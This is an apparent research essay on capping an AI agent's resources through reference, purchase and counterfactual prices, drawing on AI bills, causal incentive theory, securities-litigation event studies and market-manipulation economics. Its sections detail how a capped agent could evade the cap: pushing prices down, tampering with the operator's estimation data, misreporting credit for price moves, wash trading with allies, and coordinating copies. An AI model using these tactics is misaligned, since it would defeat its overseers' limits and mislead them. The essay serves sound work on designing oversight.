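Ethereum's solution would not work as well for an agent. *Multidimensional Blockchain Fees are (Essentially) Optimal* (2024) describes how such systems update each resource's price based on how much of it people used in earlier blocks, so users influence the prices. This barely weakens the cap, because the hard limits are in physical amounts such as bytes, and a node that runs out of disk space can't exchange spare processor time for more. But an agent can trade nearly anything for anything else with other people, so under separate limits it could again pay another firm to do its calculations.

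### Training costs in AI bills

Legislators have also used prices from a fixed date to measure computing. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have placed safety duties on developers of very large AI models. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a copy of the bill, defines these as models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, where the computing cost more than $100 million at the average market price of cloud computing when training began, "as reasonably assessed by the developer".

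Suppose a training run takes 50 million processor hours. At $2.10 an hour it costs $105 million and the duties apply. If the price drops to $1.90 an hour one week after the run starts, the duties still apply, because the cost is calculated from the price on the start date. But a developer that expects the drop can start a week later, when the run costs $95 million and falls below the threshold. The developer also assesses the cost itself, so with a run this close to the threshold, its choice of which cloud providers to include in the average price could determine whether the duties apply.

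One strength of the rule was that it used the market price of the computing, whatever the developer actually paid. A company that trained a model in its own data centre, or got free computing from an investor, would have been assigned the same cost as one that rented all its computing.

From 2027, a state agency could have changed the number of operations set in the bill. According to the law blog Inside Global Tech, it could not have changed the dollar threshold, which would only have risen with California's consumer price index, a measure of the prices households pay. If the price of a processor hour fell from $2 to $1 while consumer prices rose by 6%, the processor time needed to reach the dollar threshold would rise from 50 million hours to 106 million.

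New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began with nearly the same definition. The first Assembly draft used the average market price of cloud computing in the United States at the start of training. A later Senate version required "published" prices, which are easier for an outsider to check than privately negotiated ones. The version that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), kept this wording but counted only the cost of the final training run, no longer including earlier experiments. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models.

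New York soon replaced that definition. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 and a replacement text on 27 March 2026, with enforcement from 1 January 2027. The replacement, on the New York State Senate's website, contains no price for computing. It defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and it places the strictest duties on developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

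The law firm Cooley explains in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) that the new definition follows the law California passed after the veto, so New York may have adopted it to match California, not as a judgment on fixed prices. Revenue is easier to verify because customers have paid it, but it doesn't measure what a developer owns. An agent living on a large gift would have no revenue.

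### Counting what the agent paid

An operator could also count each holding at its purchase price. This is also a reference price, but it is fixed separately for each item on the day the agent buys it. If the agent buys one token at $1 and another at $3, they count as $4 together whatever happens to the market. The operator needs only receipts, and the rule works for a unique item as long as the agent bought it.

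In an honest purchase, the agent can lower the recorded cost only by paying less, but it can choose when and from whom to buy. If the token falls from $3 to $1, the agent can sell its tokens, buy them back and record them at $1. The operator then counts them at close to their lowest price since the agent first bought them, apart from trading costs. An ally could make this easier by buying the tokens for $1 and selling them back at the same price, even if the market price were still $3.

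The larger problem is that an agent can get resources without buying them. The table shows a possible set of holdings under a $10 million cap.

| How the agent got the holding | Recorded cost | Market value |
|---|---|---|
| Admirers sent it a million tokens | $0 | $3 million |
| It exchanged a program that cost $50,000 to write for 2 million computing credits | $50,000 | $2 million |
| It spent $400,000 on computing to write another program | $400,000 | $5 million |
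| It bought a million tokens at $1, and they rose to $3 | $1 million | $3 million |
| Total | $1.45 million | $13 million |

The agent is $3 million over the limit at market value, but at the fixed prices it has used less than 15% of its allowance. The gift is plausible, since people sent tokens to Truth Terminal's wallet after the account began promoting GOAT.

The operator could record gifts and barter at their market value on the day the agent receives them, as accountants often do. That would close the first two gaps for anything with a reliable price, although a donor and an agent working together could choose a day when the price was low or push it down themselves. The third gap is harder to close. The better an agent is at writing software, the further the recorded cost of its software falls below the true value, so the most capable agents would have the loosest caps.

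The last gap is that fixed prices don't count later gains in value. The operator could close it by revaluing the tokens at $3, but then the agent could again lower its recorded total by pushing the price down. To follow the market without including the agent's effect on it, the operator would need to know what the price would have been without the agent.

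## Can the cap use the prices that would have held without the agent?

A counterfactual price is the price that would have held if the agent had followed some stated default behaviour, such as doing nothing. Suppose the $10 million agent's sale drives its token from $3 to $1. If the price would have stayed at $3 without the sale, the agent's remaining tokens still count at $3 each. If it would have risen to $6, they count at $6. A reference price fixed at $3 in January would value the tokens correctly in the first case but undervalue them in the second.

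Let a stand for what the agent does, ā for the default, and ε for everything that affects the market from outside the agent's reach, such as the weather or a central bank's decision. Prices and holdings both depend on a and ε. The cap is

p(ā, ε)·h(a, ε) ≤ B.

The cap values the agent's actual holdings at the prices that would have held if the agent had behaved differently. Since a does not appear in p(ā, ε), the agent can't change the weights, and the cap has strong independence.

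As with reference prices, the cap does not count any wealth the agent creates by promoting its token. The bound R × B still applies, but R is now the largest ratio of p(a, ε) to p(ā, ε), which measures the agent's influence on prices. The cap is therefore loosest for the agents that can raise prices the most.

### The arrow from the price to the cap

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, provide a way to state exactly what the counterfactual price changes. A causal influence diagram has a node for the agent's decision, a node for its utility (how well it does by its own standard) and nodes for whatever else matters. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy,

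E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

for some decision d. Here U(X_d) is the utility the agent would get if X took the value that d would give it while nothing else changed. In other words, the agent's power over X matters to it, apart from anything else its decision does.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility. If there is a chain, at least some sets of numbers produce the incentive, but the diagram doesn't show how strong it is.

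Three chains matter for the agent with the tokens:

- decision → token price → recorded total → room under the cap → utility
- decision → holdings → recorded total → room under the cap → utility
- decision → token price → money from sales → utility

Using the counterfactual price removes the arrow from the token price to the recorded total. The total instead depends on the counterfactual price, a separate node that the agent's decision can't affect. This breaks the first chain. The second remains, as it should, because an agent that gives tokens away ought to get room under its cap. The third also remains, so the agent still has an ordinary trader's reasons to want a high price when it sells and a low one when it buys.

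*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if one of these chains runs through the outcome to the agent's utility. An agent under a counterfactual cap could still push the price down on purpose, but not in order to make room under the cap.

Researchers first used the same construction for agents that might influence their own instructions. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) describes telling an agent to pursue whatever goal someone would have written down an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent on. An agent that obeys gains nothing by pressuring that person. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) diagrams this with two copies of most nodes, one for what happens and one for what would have happened under a safe policy. The agent's reward depends on the real state of the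 world and the counterfactual instructions, much as the cap combines real holdings with counterfactual prices.

The construction also makes the agent ignore real changes. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* notes that such an agent may disregard a genuine new instruction if people would not have given it under the safe policy. Similarly, if the $10 million agent launches a better payment service and makes its token worthless, the million tokens still count as $3 million.

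The theorem covers one agent making one decision, but a market has many agents making many decisions. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) describes the extension to that case as future work.

### Agents trained to ignore their effect on prices

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalize the repair. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. One of their examples is the market price of an asset, because deliberately influencing it may be illegal manipulation. They train the agent to judge each action a by

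U(a, Z_ā),

where Z_ā is the value that the delicate variable Z would have had under the default action. Everything else responds to a as usual. The agent therefore counts the effects of its action along every path except those through Z.

In a small test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective plans as if the person will stay put, so it takes the long way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short way. An agent that treated the token price like this would not push it down to make room under the cap, but would respond normally to a fall that had already happened.

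This approach could also remove the agent's ordinary trading reasons for moving the price, which a counterfactual cap leaves in place. But the operator would have to control the agent's goals through training, and another company may have trained the agent.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to choose Z_ā. The best is to simulate a trustworthy default policy. If that is impossible, the designer can use a rule for how the variable normally changes, or freeze it at its current value. For a token, freezing means using the current price as the reference price, and a suitable rule might be to follow the average price of similar tokens. The chosen value must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the agent will again have an incentive to move the price.

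An agent can still influence something after its incentive to do so is removed. In a second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues simulated a system that recommends articles to users, whose tastes shift towards whatever they see. The path-specific objective slowed this shift without much loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations changed the users' tastes to some extent. Likewise, an agent that sells tokens lowers their price even if it has no incentive to. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues for a broader notion of incentive that would include such accidental influence.

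Later papers have applied these ideas to other problems. *Human Control* (2023) shows that an older method, which makes an agent prepare for a shutdown order without trying to influence whether it comes, is a special case of a path-specific objective. *MONA* (2025) uses the test for chains of arrows to prove that an agent trained to care only about the reward and approval for its current step has no incentive to control later steps. Such an agent would have no reason to lower a price today to affect a check next month. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) still uses the diagrams to formalize its problem.

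### What would the agent have done instead?

The cap is incomplete until the operator chooses ā. Researchers have compared several defaults while trying to stop agents from causing unnecessary damage. In Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agent receives its reward minus a penalty,

r − β·d(s, s′),

where s is the state of the world, s′ is a baseline state, d measures the difference between them and β sets the size of the penalty. The baseline can be the starting state, the state if the agent had done nothing since the start (inaction), or the state if it had done nothing in place of its latest action (stepwise inaction).

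These baselines can give very different caps. Suppose the token costs $3 on 1 January and would have reached $4 by 30 June without the agent, but the agent's sales and announcements hold the price down. If the agent had stopped at the end of May, the price on 30 June would be $2, but it kept selling in June, so the price is $1.90. The table shows how a million tokens would count toward a $10 million cap under each baseline.

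| Default behaviour | Price used | Value of the tokens | Room for other assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | $3.00 | $3 million | $7 million |
| Inaction since 1 January | $4.00 | $4 million | $6 million |
| Inaction in June only | $2.00 | $2 million | $8 million |
| None (live price) | $1.90 | $1.9 million | $8.1 million |

Krakovna and colleagues favour stepwise inaction because the other baselines produced odd behaviour in their experiments. With the starting state as the baseline, an agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating it would be irreversible. With the inaction baseline, an agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt, then put it back so that it would break, because it would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

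Neither problem should carry over to a cap. A penalty for differences from the baseline gives the agent a reason to bring the world closer to it, but a cap only takes a price from the baseline. Stepwise inaction therefore loses its main advantage. It also lets the agent change the weights if the agent starts early enough, because the baseline price includes the effects of its past actions. If the agent lowers the token's price by 5% each month and the falls last, the price goes from $3 to $1.62 in a year. A monthly stepwise baseline leaves out only the final month's fall and gives $1.71.

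Delayed effects cause a similar problem. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if an agent puts a vase on a moving belt and it breaks several steps later, the baseline already includes the vase on the belt. They deal with this by simulating what would follow from each state if the agent did nothing more. An agent might quietly build a rival payment service in January that makes the token's price fall in April. A monthly baseline would already include the rival by then.

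Inaction since the start avoids these problems, but "doing nothing" can be hard to define. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an agent driving a car on a highway, where doing nothing probably means a crash. Suppose our agent runs the payment network that gives the token its value. If it had done nothing since 1 January, the network would have stopped and the token might cost $0.10. The million tokens would then count as $100,000, and the agent could hold 100 million tokens under its cap.

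The operator could choose a different default, such as running the network as in December without trading, which might give a price of $3. If the default were instead that nobody ever deployed the agent, another company might have run the network less well, and the token might cost $2.50. Lindner and colleagues note that never deploying an agent differs from deploying one that does nothing, because the agent's presence can itself have an effect. They consider it an open problem how to design safe baselines for tasks that need continuous control.

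The operator also has to decide which agents' behaviour to change when estimating the price. Suppose a hundred identical agents together push the token's price from $3 to $1.50, each lowering it by 1.5 cents. If each agent's cap removes only that agent's influence, every cap uses a price of $1.515. To get $3, the operator would have to estimate the price as if all hundred agents followed the default, including any that belong to other people.

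Once the default is settled, the price may still be very sensitive to small events. One sale in January can change who owns the token, who talks about it and what it sells for in June. Lindner and colleagues describe this problem for any environment where small disturbances grow. Even a perfect simulator would give a wide range of June prices, because the operator would not know every detail of ε, and the cap would have to use some average of them.

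### But-for prices in court

Nobody can observe the price without the agent, because the agent is already in the market. American courts have to estimate a similar price when investors sue a company for fraud. An investor who overpaid because of a false statement needs to show what the shares would have cost without the fraud. Fisch, Gelbach and Klick (2018), in *The Logic and Limits of Event Studies in Securities Fraud Litigation*, explain the usual method.

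An expert first uses data from ordinary days to estimate how the company's shares move with the wider market or industry. The expert then uses this relationship to predict the shares' return on the day of the event and subtracts the prediction from the actual return. The expert checks whether this difference, called the excess return, is unusually large compared with excess returns on ordinary days.

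Suppose the agent makes an announcement and its token falls 8%, from $3 to $2.76. Similar tokens fall 3% that day, and this token normally moves with them, so its estimated price without the announcement is $2.91 and its excess return is −5%. An operator could use the $2.91 price in the cap.

The test misses many real effects. Courts usually want a result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. Fisch and colleagues cite a calculation by Alon Brav and J. B. Heaton that, for a share whose excess returns have a standard deviation of 1.5%, the test misses a true 2% fall 73.4% of the time. A thinly traded token is usually more volatile. If its standard deviation is 5%, even a test that looks only for falls would miss a true 5% drop about three times in four. An operator who corrected the price only after a statistically significant result would therefore leave most such drops uncorrected.

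The choice of statistical method can also decide the outcome. In a case against Halliburton, an oil-services company, the trial court found no price impact from news on 4 December 2001 and did not let investors sue as a group over it. Fisch and colleagues corrected what they consider errors in the expert's method and got the opposite result under the same 5% standard.

An event study can't separate the effects of two pieces of news released at the same time. Fisch and colleagues warn that executives may exploit this by releasing bad news that reveals a fraud together with other news, and they cite some evidence that such bundling reduces the cost of lawsuits. An agent could time its announcements in the same way. An agent can also influence a price without visibly moving it. If a false statement only confirms what investors already believe, the price stays the same when it should have fallen.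 Similarly, an agent that sells steadily while good news arrives might keep a token at $3 when it would have risen to $4, without causing an unusual return on any day.

Experts sometimes try to measure an effect over a longer period. Investors in the lender Household International accused it of hiding predatory lending and late payments. Their expert, Daniel Fischel, used two methods, according to Compass Lexecon (2009), the consulting firm he chaired. One measured how the share price reacted to specific disclosures. The other, called a leakage model, assumed that the truth had reached the market gradually and examined price movements over a longer period. The National Law Review reports that the first method put the inflation in the share price at $7.97 and the second put it at $23.94.

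The jury accepted the larger figure, and the judgment came to $2.46 billion. In 2015 an appeals court ordered a new trial, partly because the expert had not adequately addressed whether other news about the company contributed to the fall, according to Justia's *Glickenhaus & Co. v. Household Int'l, Inc* (2015). The leakage model adjusted for general market movements, but it could still attribute a fall to the fraud when something else at the company had caused it. Judge Diane Sykes accepted the defendants' point that the model left out such factors, according to Courthouse News.

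### Ordinary trades and a year of influence

An operator can correct for an ordinary trade fairly well, because it knows the size of the trade and can use an impact formula. In the earlier example, the agent sold one day's volume and the token fell 5%, from $3 to $2.85. Dividing $2.85 by 0.95 recovers the original $3. If half the fall has since reversed, the market price is $2.925 and the same correction gives $3.08, an error of less than 3%.

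But the agent may be able to use the correction itself to change the weights again. Suppose it buys 62,500 tokens and waits until the effect on the price has faded completely and the token is back at $3. If the operator's formula corrects for a lasting rise of 5%, it gives a counterfactual price of $2.86. The agent's 1,062,500 tokens are then undervalued by about $152,000.

A year of the agent's influence on prices is much harder to correct for, because no impact formula covers all the changes involved. The agent may have hired engineers away from competitors, signed long contracts for chips and released software that changed which services people use. Its competitors would have responded, which would have affected prices too.

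An event study over the whole year would not help much either. A token with a daily volatility of 5% typically moves by about 5% × √250, or 79%, in 250 trading days, so an operator could hardly pick out a 20% fall that the agent caused. The agent may also have moved the comparison prices. If its orders raise the price of every kind of memory chip by 30%, the chips it owns rise no more than the others, so the excess return is zero and the operator would detect no influence.

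### The agent's effect on the data

Estimating these prices is therefore another form of mark-to-model valuation. Someone has to choose the comparison group, the time period and the assumptions about how the agent's price impact fades, and each choice can change the total. The operator at least starts from a real market price, so the possible error is small after a few recorded trades. But after the agent has influenced prices for a year, two defensible models might disagree as much as the two in the Household case.

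Write P̃ for the true counterfactual price and P̂ for the operator's estimate of it. The agent can't affect P̃, which settles the matter as far as the definition goes. But the recorded total uses P̂, which the operator calculates from data, and that creates a new chain:

decision → data → P̂ → recorded total → room under the cap → utility.

The theorem of Everitt and colleagues implies that the agent may now have an incentive to control the data. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* discusses the same weakness in agents that learn from rewards. It gives a hypothetical example in which the rule for giving rewards is intact but its input is false. A self-driving car finds a fault that makes its satellite receiver report that it has arrived, so it stops driving.

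The operator can break the chain by using only data that the agent can't affect, but this leaves out information that the estimate needs.

| Data used for the estimate | How the agent could affect it | What the estimate leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Prices from before the agent started | It can't, if it had no influence then | All later news |
| Current prices of similar tokens | By trading those tokens or changing the whole industry | News about this token alone |
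| This token's current price, corrected for recorded trades | By trading when the formula is wrong, or by using words or new products | The agent's influence outside its recorded trades |

An estimate from the first kind of data is strongly independent of the agent, but it is only a forecast made in advance, so it amounts to a reference price. Estimates from the other two kinds follow the market better, but they give the agent a way to influence its own cap.

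The agent may also have the best records of what it did and how others responded, so the operator would depend on it for evidence. If a token has risen to $6, the agent gains by taking credit for the rise, because that lowers the estimate of what the price would have been without it. If the token has fallen to $1, the agent gains by denying any role in the fall.

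## How small must an agent be for prices not to depend on it?

If an agent is too small to affect prices, the operator can value its resources at market prices, because those prices would be the same without the agent. Economists call a trader who treats prices as given a price-taker. A larger trader can usually do better by taking its own influence on prices into account.

*A note on Gale's example* (Aumann and Peleg, 1974) describes an extreme case in which a trader gains by throwing property away. Suppose Alice owns 20 units of good x and Bob owns 10 units of good y. They have the same tastes and like to use the two goods together. At the price that balances supply and demand, a unit of y costs 8 units of x, and Alice ends up with 4 units of x and 2 of y. If she destroys half of her x before trading, x becomes so much scarcer that a unit of y costs only one unit of x, and she ends up with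 5 units of each.

Hiding the 10 units works even better, because Alice can take them out after trading and have 15 units of x and 5 of y. In 1979 Andrew Postlewaite proved that this problem extends beyond markets. Under any rule for exchanging goods that leaves nobody worse off and no mutually beneficial trade undone, somebody can sometimes gain by withholding part of what they own.

Suppose Alice is under a cap of 12, measured in units of x. Her first bundle, 4 units of x and 2 of y, is worth 4 + 2 × 8 = 20, which is over the cap. Her second bundle has more of both goods but is worth only 5 + 5 = 10, which is under the cap. When a trader is this large, the market value of her holdings can fall even when she holds more of every good.

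### What happens as the market grows

Postlewaite and Roberts (1976) prove in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies* that the most any one trader can gain by manipulating prices goes to zero as the number of traders grows, if either of two conditions holds. The first is that the economy grows by replication, adding equal numbers of exact copies of each original trader. The second is that the growing economies approach a limit at which prices respond continuously, so a very small change in what people own or want cannot make prices jump.

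Replicating the traders quickly removes Alice's gain from destroying x. Suppose that x units of one good and y of the other give each trader a satisfaction of (x⁻² + y⁻²)^(−1/2), which fits the prices above and doubles when both amounts double. With one Alice and one Bob, Alice gains most by destroying about 13 units of x, which raises her satisfaction by 115%. With two Alices and two Bobs, one Alice acting alone does best by destroying 4.4 units and gains only 2.5%. With three of each, destroying any amount makes her worse off. Hiding a little x still benefits her, but the benefit shrinks as the market grows.

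Azevedo and Budish (2016), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, turn the same idea into a test for auctions and other ways of allocating things. An allocation rule is strategy-proof if telling the truth is always the best choice, whatever anyone else does. Few useful rules pass, so they ask only that lying gain almost nothing in a large market. The *Supplementary Appendix to “Strategy-proofness in the Large”* writes this as

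u_t[φⁿ(t, m)] ≥ u_t[φⁿ(t′, m)] − ε.

Here t is what a participant truly wants, t′ is any false report, and u_t is the participant's true satisfaction. The term φⁿ(t, m) is the outcome that someone who reports t can expect among n participants when the others' reports are independent draws from a distribution m. For every m that gives each possible report some chance, and every ε above zero, the inequality must hold once n is large enough.

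The random draws matter because even a huge market can be so finely balanced that one bid changes the price a lot. But a participant who doesn't know exactly what the others will do can't count on making that bid, just as one coin toss among thousands is very unlikely to decide whether heads or tails wins.

When all winners of an auction pay the same market-clearing price, a small enough bidder has little effect on that price and so gains little by bidding below its true value. If each winner pays its own bid instead, even a tiny bidder saves money by bidding less. A cap on an agent's resources can include assets that resemble either case. Making the agent smaller helps with a token that has a market price, because the agent then has less effect on that price. It doesn't help with software that the agent values itself, because an agent of any size can make room under the cap by lowering its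 estimate.

### How much a small buyer can gain

Postlewaite and Roberts proved that the gain disappears in the limit, but an operator faces a market of a particular size. In *Incentive ratio*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022) look for bounds that hold in markets of any size. They study Fisher markets, in which buyers bring only money, report what they want, and receive goods at the prices that clear the market. The incentive ratio is the largest factor by which a buyer can raise its satisfaction by lying while everyone else's reports stay the same.

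Polak (2016), in *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies*, asks the same question about traders who bring goods instead of money. The table shows the largest possible ratios.

| How participants value goods | They bring money | They bring goods |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (one good replaces another at a fixed rate) | 2 | No limit |
| Cobb–Douglas (each spends a fixed share of its budget on each good) | e^(1/e) ≈ 1.445 | No limit |
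| Leontief (goods are useful only in fixed proportions) | 2 | No limit |

The ratios in the middle column are worst cases. In one ordinary example with Cobb–Douglas preferences, lying raises a buyer's satisfaction by only 3%. Chen and colleagues also simulated markets with 10 to 30 buyers and 10 to 100 goods, trying 1,000 random lies in each market. The largest gain was 15%, and in some markets none of the lies helped. An agent would search for a good lie instead of trying them at random, so it might gain more.

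A capped agent is closer to the traders in the last column, because the value of what it owns depends on prices. Polak's unlimited gains come from extreme cases, such as one trader owning all of a good. If every trader owns some of every good, and every good has at least one trader who wants it, the Cobb–Douglas ratio can't exceed the number of goods. Polak found a three-good example with a ratio of about 1.50.

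Chen and colleagues find that, in the worst cases, a buyer with little money can have more influence than a rich one. When goods are substitutes and preferences scale with quantity, a buyer with a fraction e of all the money has a ratio of at most 2 − e, so the limit is loosest for the poorest buyers. A rich buyer has less left to gain because it already gets much of what is for sale.

In their worst case, put in dollars, an agent has $10 million and another buyer has $990 million. There are two goods. Neither buyer cares much about the first, but the agent cares about it more than the other buyer does. If both are honest, the agent buys all of the first good for $10 million. If the agent claims to care as little as the other buyer, the price of the first good falls to $100,000. The agent can still buy all of it and spend the remaining $9.9 million on the second good. These purchases would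 be worth $19.8 million at the honest prices, but at the new prices they count as $10 million toward the cap.

The agent has 1% of the money in this economy but buys 100% of one good. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2016), in *Incentives for Strategic Behavior in Fisher Market Games*, find that a buyer's possible gain from strategic behavior shrinks proportionally as its largest share of any one good falls. An operator therefore needs to compare the cap with the size of each market the agent uses, not with that of the whole economy.

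Even that may not be enough in unusual markets. In another example from the 2022 paper, the large buyer values one good highly up to a certain amount and much less beyond it. Supply almost exactly matches that amount, so a wide range of prices would nearly clear the market, and a small buyer's report determines which price is chosen. With 1% of the money, the small buyer can make itself at least 50 times better off. The continuity condition of Postlewaite and Roberts excludes this sensitivity.

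### Comparing the cap with the market

The square-root law gives a rough test for real assets. With Y = 1 and a daily volatility of 2%, selling a holding worth B dollars in a market that trades V dollars a day lowers the price by about

2% × √(B/V).

The table shows the result when the agent puts its whole cap into one asset and then sells all of it.

| Cap | $1 billion traded a day | $10 million traded a day | $100,000 traded a day |
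|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |
| $10 million | 0.2% | 2% | 20% |
| $1 billion | 2% | 20% | Outside the formula's range |

A cap at market prices assumes that the agent doesn't affect those prices. This is nearly true for a $10 million cap in a market that trades $1 billion a day, but false in a market that trades $100,000 a day. The 20% figure is uncertain, because a $10 million holding equals 100 days' trading in the smaller market and an orderly sale would take about two years.

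An agent that wants to lower its recorded total will sell only part of its holding. If it sells a fraction f, the operator undervalues the rest by

(1 − f)B × 2% × √(fB/V).

The agent can hide the most when f is one-third. It can then hide about $7,700 of its $10 million in the deep market and about $770,000 in the thin one. By the same formula, the sale costs it about $2,600 in the deep market and $257,000 in the thin one.

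In both markets the agent loses about 33 cents for each dollar it hides, so the deep market deters manipulation no better than the thin one. Weak independence fails in both if the agent values a dollar of room at more than 33 cents. But the agent can gain very little room in the deep market, whatever its goals are.

Because the formula covers only orderly sales, the operator should use an average price over at least a day.

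To keep the effect below some tolerance ι, the operator can turn the formula round:

B ≤ V × (ι/σ)².

For a tolerance of 0.2% and a volatility of 2%, the largest safe holding is 1% of a day's trading. A cap of $10 billion would require a market that trades $1 trillion a day, far more than any company's shares do. The $10 million agent's token has a volatility of 5%, and only $187,500 of it changes hands on a normal day, so the agent's million tokens are far above the safe limit of 100 tokens, or $300 worth.

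### Trading more than it holds

Under a holdings cap, an agent can still sell far more in a year than it owns at any one time. Suppose it runs a service that brings in $1 million of tokens a day, and it sells them and spends the cash on computing the same day, so the tokens never build up. If $10 million of the token trades each day, a year's sales equal 36.5 days' volume. With daily volatility of 2%, and if the square-root law holds for such a long order, these sales would lower the price by about 12%, even if the agent doesn't intend to manipulate it. A single sale of a $10 million holding would lower the price by 2%.

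The operator could also limit turnover, meaning how much the agent buys and sells over a period. For a tolerance of 0.2%, the agent's net sales over the whole period would have to stay below $100,000, an amount this agent takes in every two and a half hours. A short period makes the limit less restrictive but ignores older sales that may still be holding the price down. Since researchers disagree about how much of a trade's market impact lasts, the operator has no agreed way to choose the period.

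A limit on net sales also doesn't restrict round trips like those in Tsaknaki and colleagues' simulated market, where a trader could move the price with net sales of zero. A limit on total purchases and sales would restrict them, but it would also restrict an agent with an honest need to trade often.

Borrowing lets an agent trade with more than its own money. A joint cap should count assets without subtracting debts, so that it includes borrowed money that the agent keeps. This count still misses tokens that the agent borrows and sells if it spends the proceeds before the next check.

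Futures contracts, which commit people to buy or sell later at a price they agree now, are harder to count because a new contract is worth roughly nothing to either side. If a broker asks for a 5% deposit, an agent with $10 million can sell futures on $200 million of an asset. If selling futures moves the price as much as selling the asset itself, the price in the $1 billion market falls by 0.9% instead of 0.2%. The operator can close this gap by counting the full $200 million towards the cap.

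### Many copies of one agent

The theorems about large markets assume that traders act separately. Adding traders doesn't reduce their combined influence on prices if they all do the same thing. In the replicated economy, one Alice among three loses by destroying her goods. But if all three Alices destroy half of their x, the price changes exactly as it did with only one Alice, and each ends up with 5 units of each good.

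Azevedo and Budish's test also depends on this, because it treats the other participants' reports as independent. They describe a system that the Wharton business school introduced in 2013 to allocate course places. Wharton told students they couldn't influence the prices because each was only one of 1,600. That advice would have been wrong if 400 of them had let the same AI system choose their reports.

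If N copies each sell a holding of B dollars at the same time, the square-root law gives a fall of

σ√(NB/V).

When each copy is capped at $10 million in the $1 billion market, a hundred copies move the price by 2% and ten thousand move it by 20%. If each of the hundred sells a third of its holding, each can hide about $77,000 instead of $7,700. Together they hide $7.7 million, a thousand times what one agent could hide alone. The shuffled Tokyo orders support adding the copies together this way.

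The 2016 paper by Chen and colleagues also covers groups of buyers who coordinate their lies. If a group's largest share of any good is s, its satisfaction can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − s). If each copy of an agent has a 0.1% share, the limit is 1.001 for one copy, 1.11 for a hundred copies and 2 for five hundred.

Human companies find it hard to cooperate to keep prices up in a large market. In the usual theory, they watch one another and punish any company that breaks the agreement. Green's *Noncooperative Price Taking in Large Dynamic Markets* shows that when there are many companies, each one's behavior is too hard to observe for this to work unless everyone has extraordinarily precise information. Copies of one agent with a shared goal might not need to watch each other to cooperate.

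An operator could allow for copies by dividing the limit among them. With a tolerance of 0.2% in the $1 billion market, a hundred copies could hold $100,000 each, and ten thousand could hold $1,000 each. But if every new copy gets its own allowance, an agent can raise its total limit by making more copies. A single limit on the group's combined holdings removes that incentive.

The operator then has to decide which agents belong to the group, which is hard when copies work for different owners who don't share records, or when models with similar training trade alike without being copies.

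### Influence that needs no trade

An agent with little money can still move a price by making an announcement, so comparing its cap with trading volume doesn't capture all its influence. Even its small trades can move a price if other traders infer something from them. For example, if the engineer who maintains a payment network sells a few of the network's tokens, other traders may suspect a fault and sell theirs.

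*On Price-Taking Behavior in Asymmetric Information Economies* uses the idea of "informational size", which is roughly how much one trader's private knowledge would change everyone's estimates, given what the others know. When only a few producers have private information, each is informationally large and can gain by hiding what it knows, even in a market whose prices would otherwise reveal it. Replicating the economy makes each producer informationally smaller. But if an agent is the only one that understands its own software, adding thousands of uninformed people to the market doesn't make the agent less informed or easier to replace as a source of that information.

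Limits on holdings and turnover don't affect this. An operator could require the agent to publish what it knows before trading, but would need a way to tell whether the agent had left anything out.

### A list of permitted markets

The operator could let the agent hold only assets from a list of deep markets, with a maximum holding for each based on its volatility and daily trading volume. The joint cap would still limit the total. This brings back separate limits, but their purpose is now to keep each price reliable. Within those limits, the agent can still choose how to divide its total among the listed assets.

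The list needs accurate figures for trading volume. An agent and an ally could sell the same tokens back and forth to make a thin market look deep. If they passed $10 million of tokens between them a hundred times a day, a market with $100,000 of other daily trading would appear to trade about $1 billion. Leaving out the agent's own trades helps only if the operator can also recognize the ally's.

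Market depth can also shrink in a crisis. If volatility doubles and trading volume halves, the largest safe holding falls to one-eighth of its previous size. An agent at its limit would then have to sell seven-eighths of its holding just as selling became harder, and other agents with the same list would be selling too. The operator could avoid these forced sales by basing the limits on the worst conditions of the past several years, but the limits would then be much lower in normal times.

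Private software, unpublished data and access rights have no daily trading, so V is zero and the formula does not allow the agent to hold any of them. That might suit an agent that manages a share portfolio, but not one that writes software.
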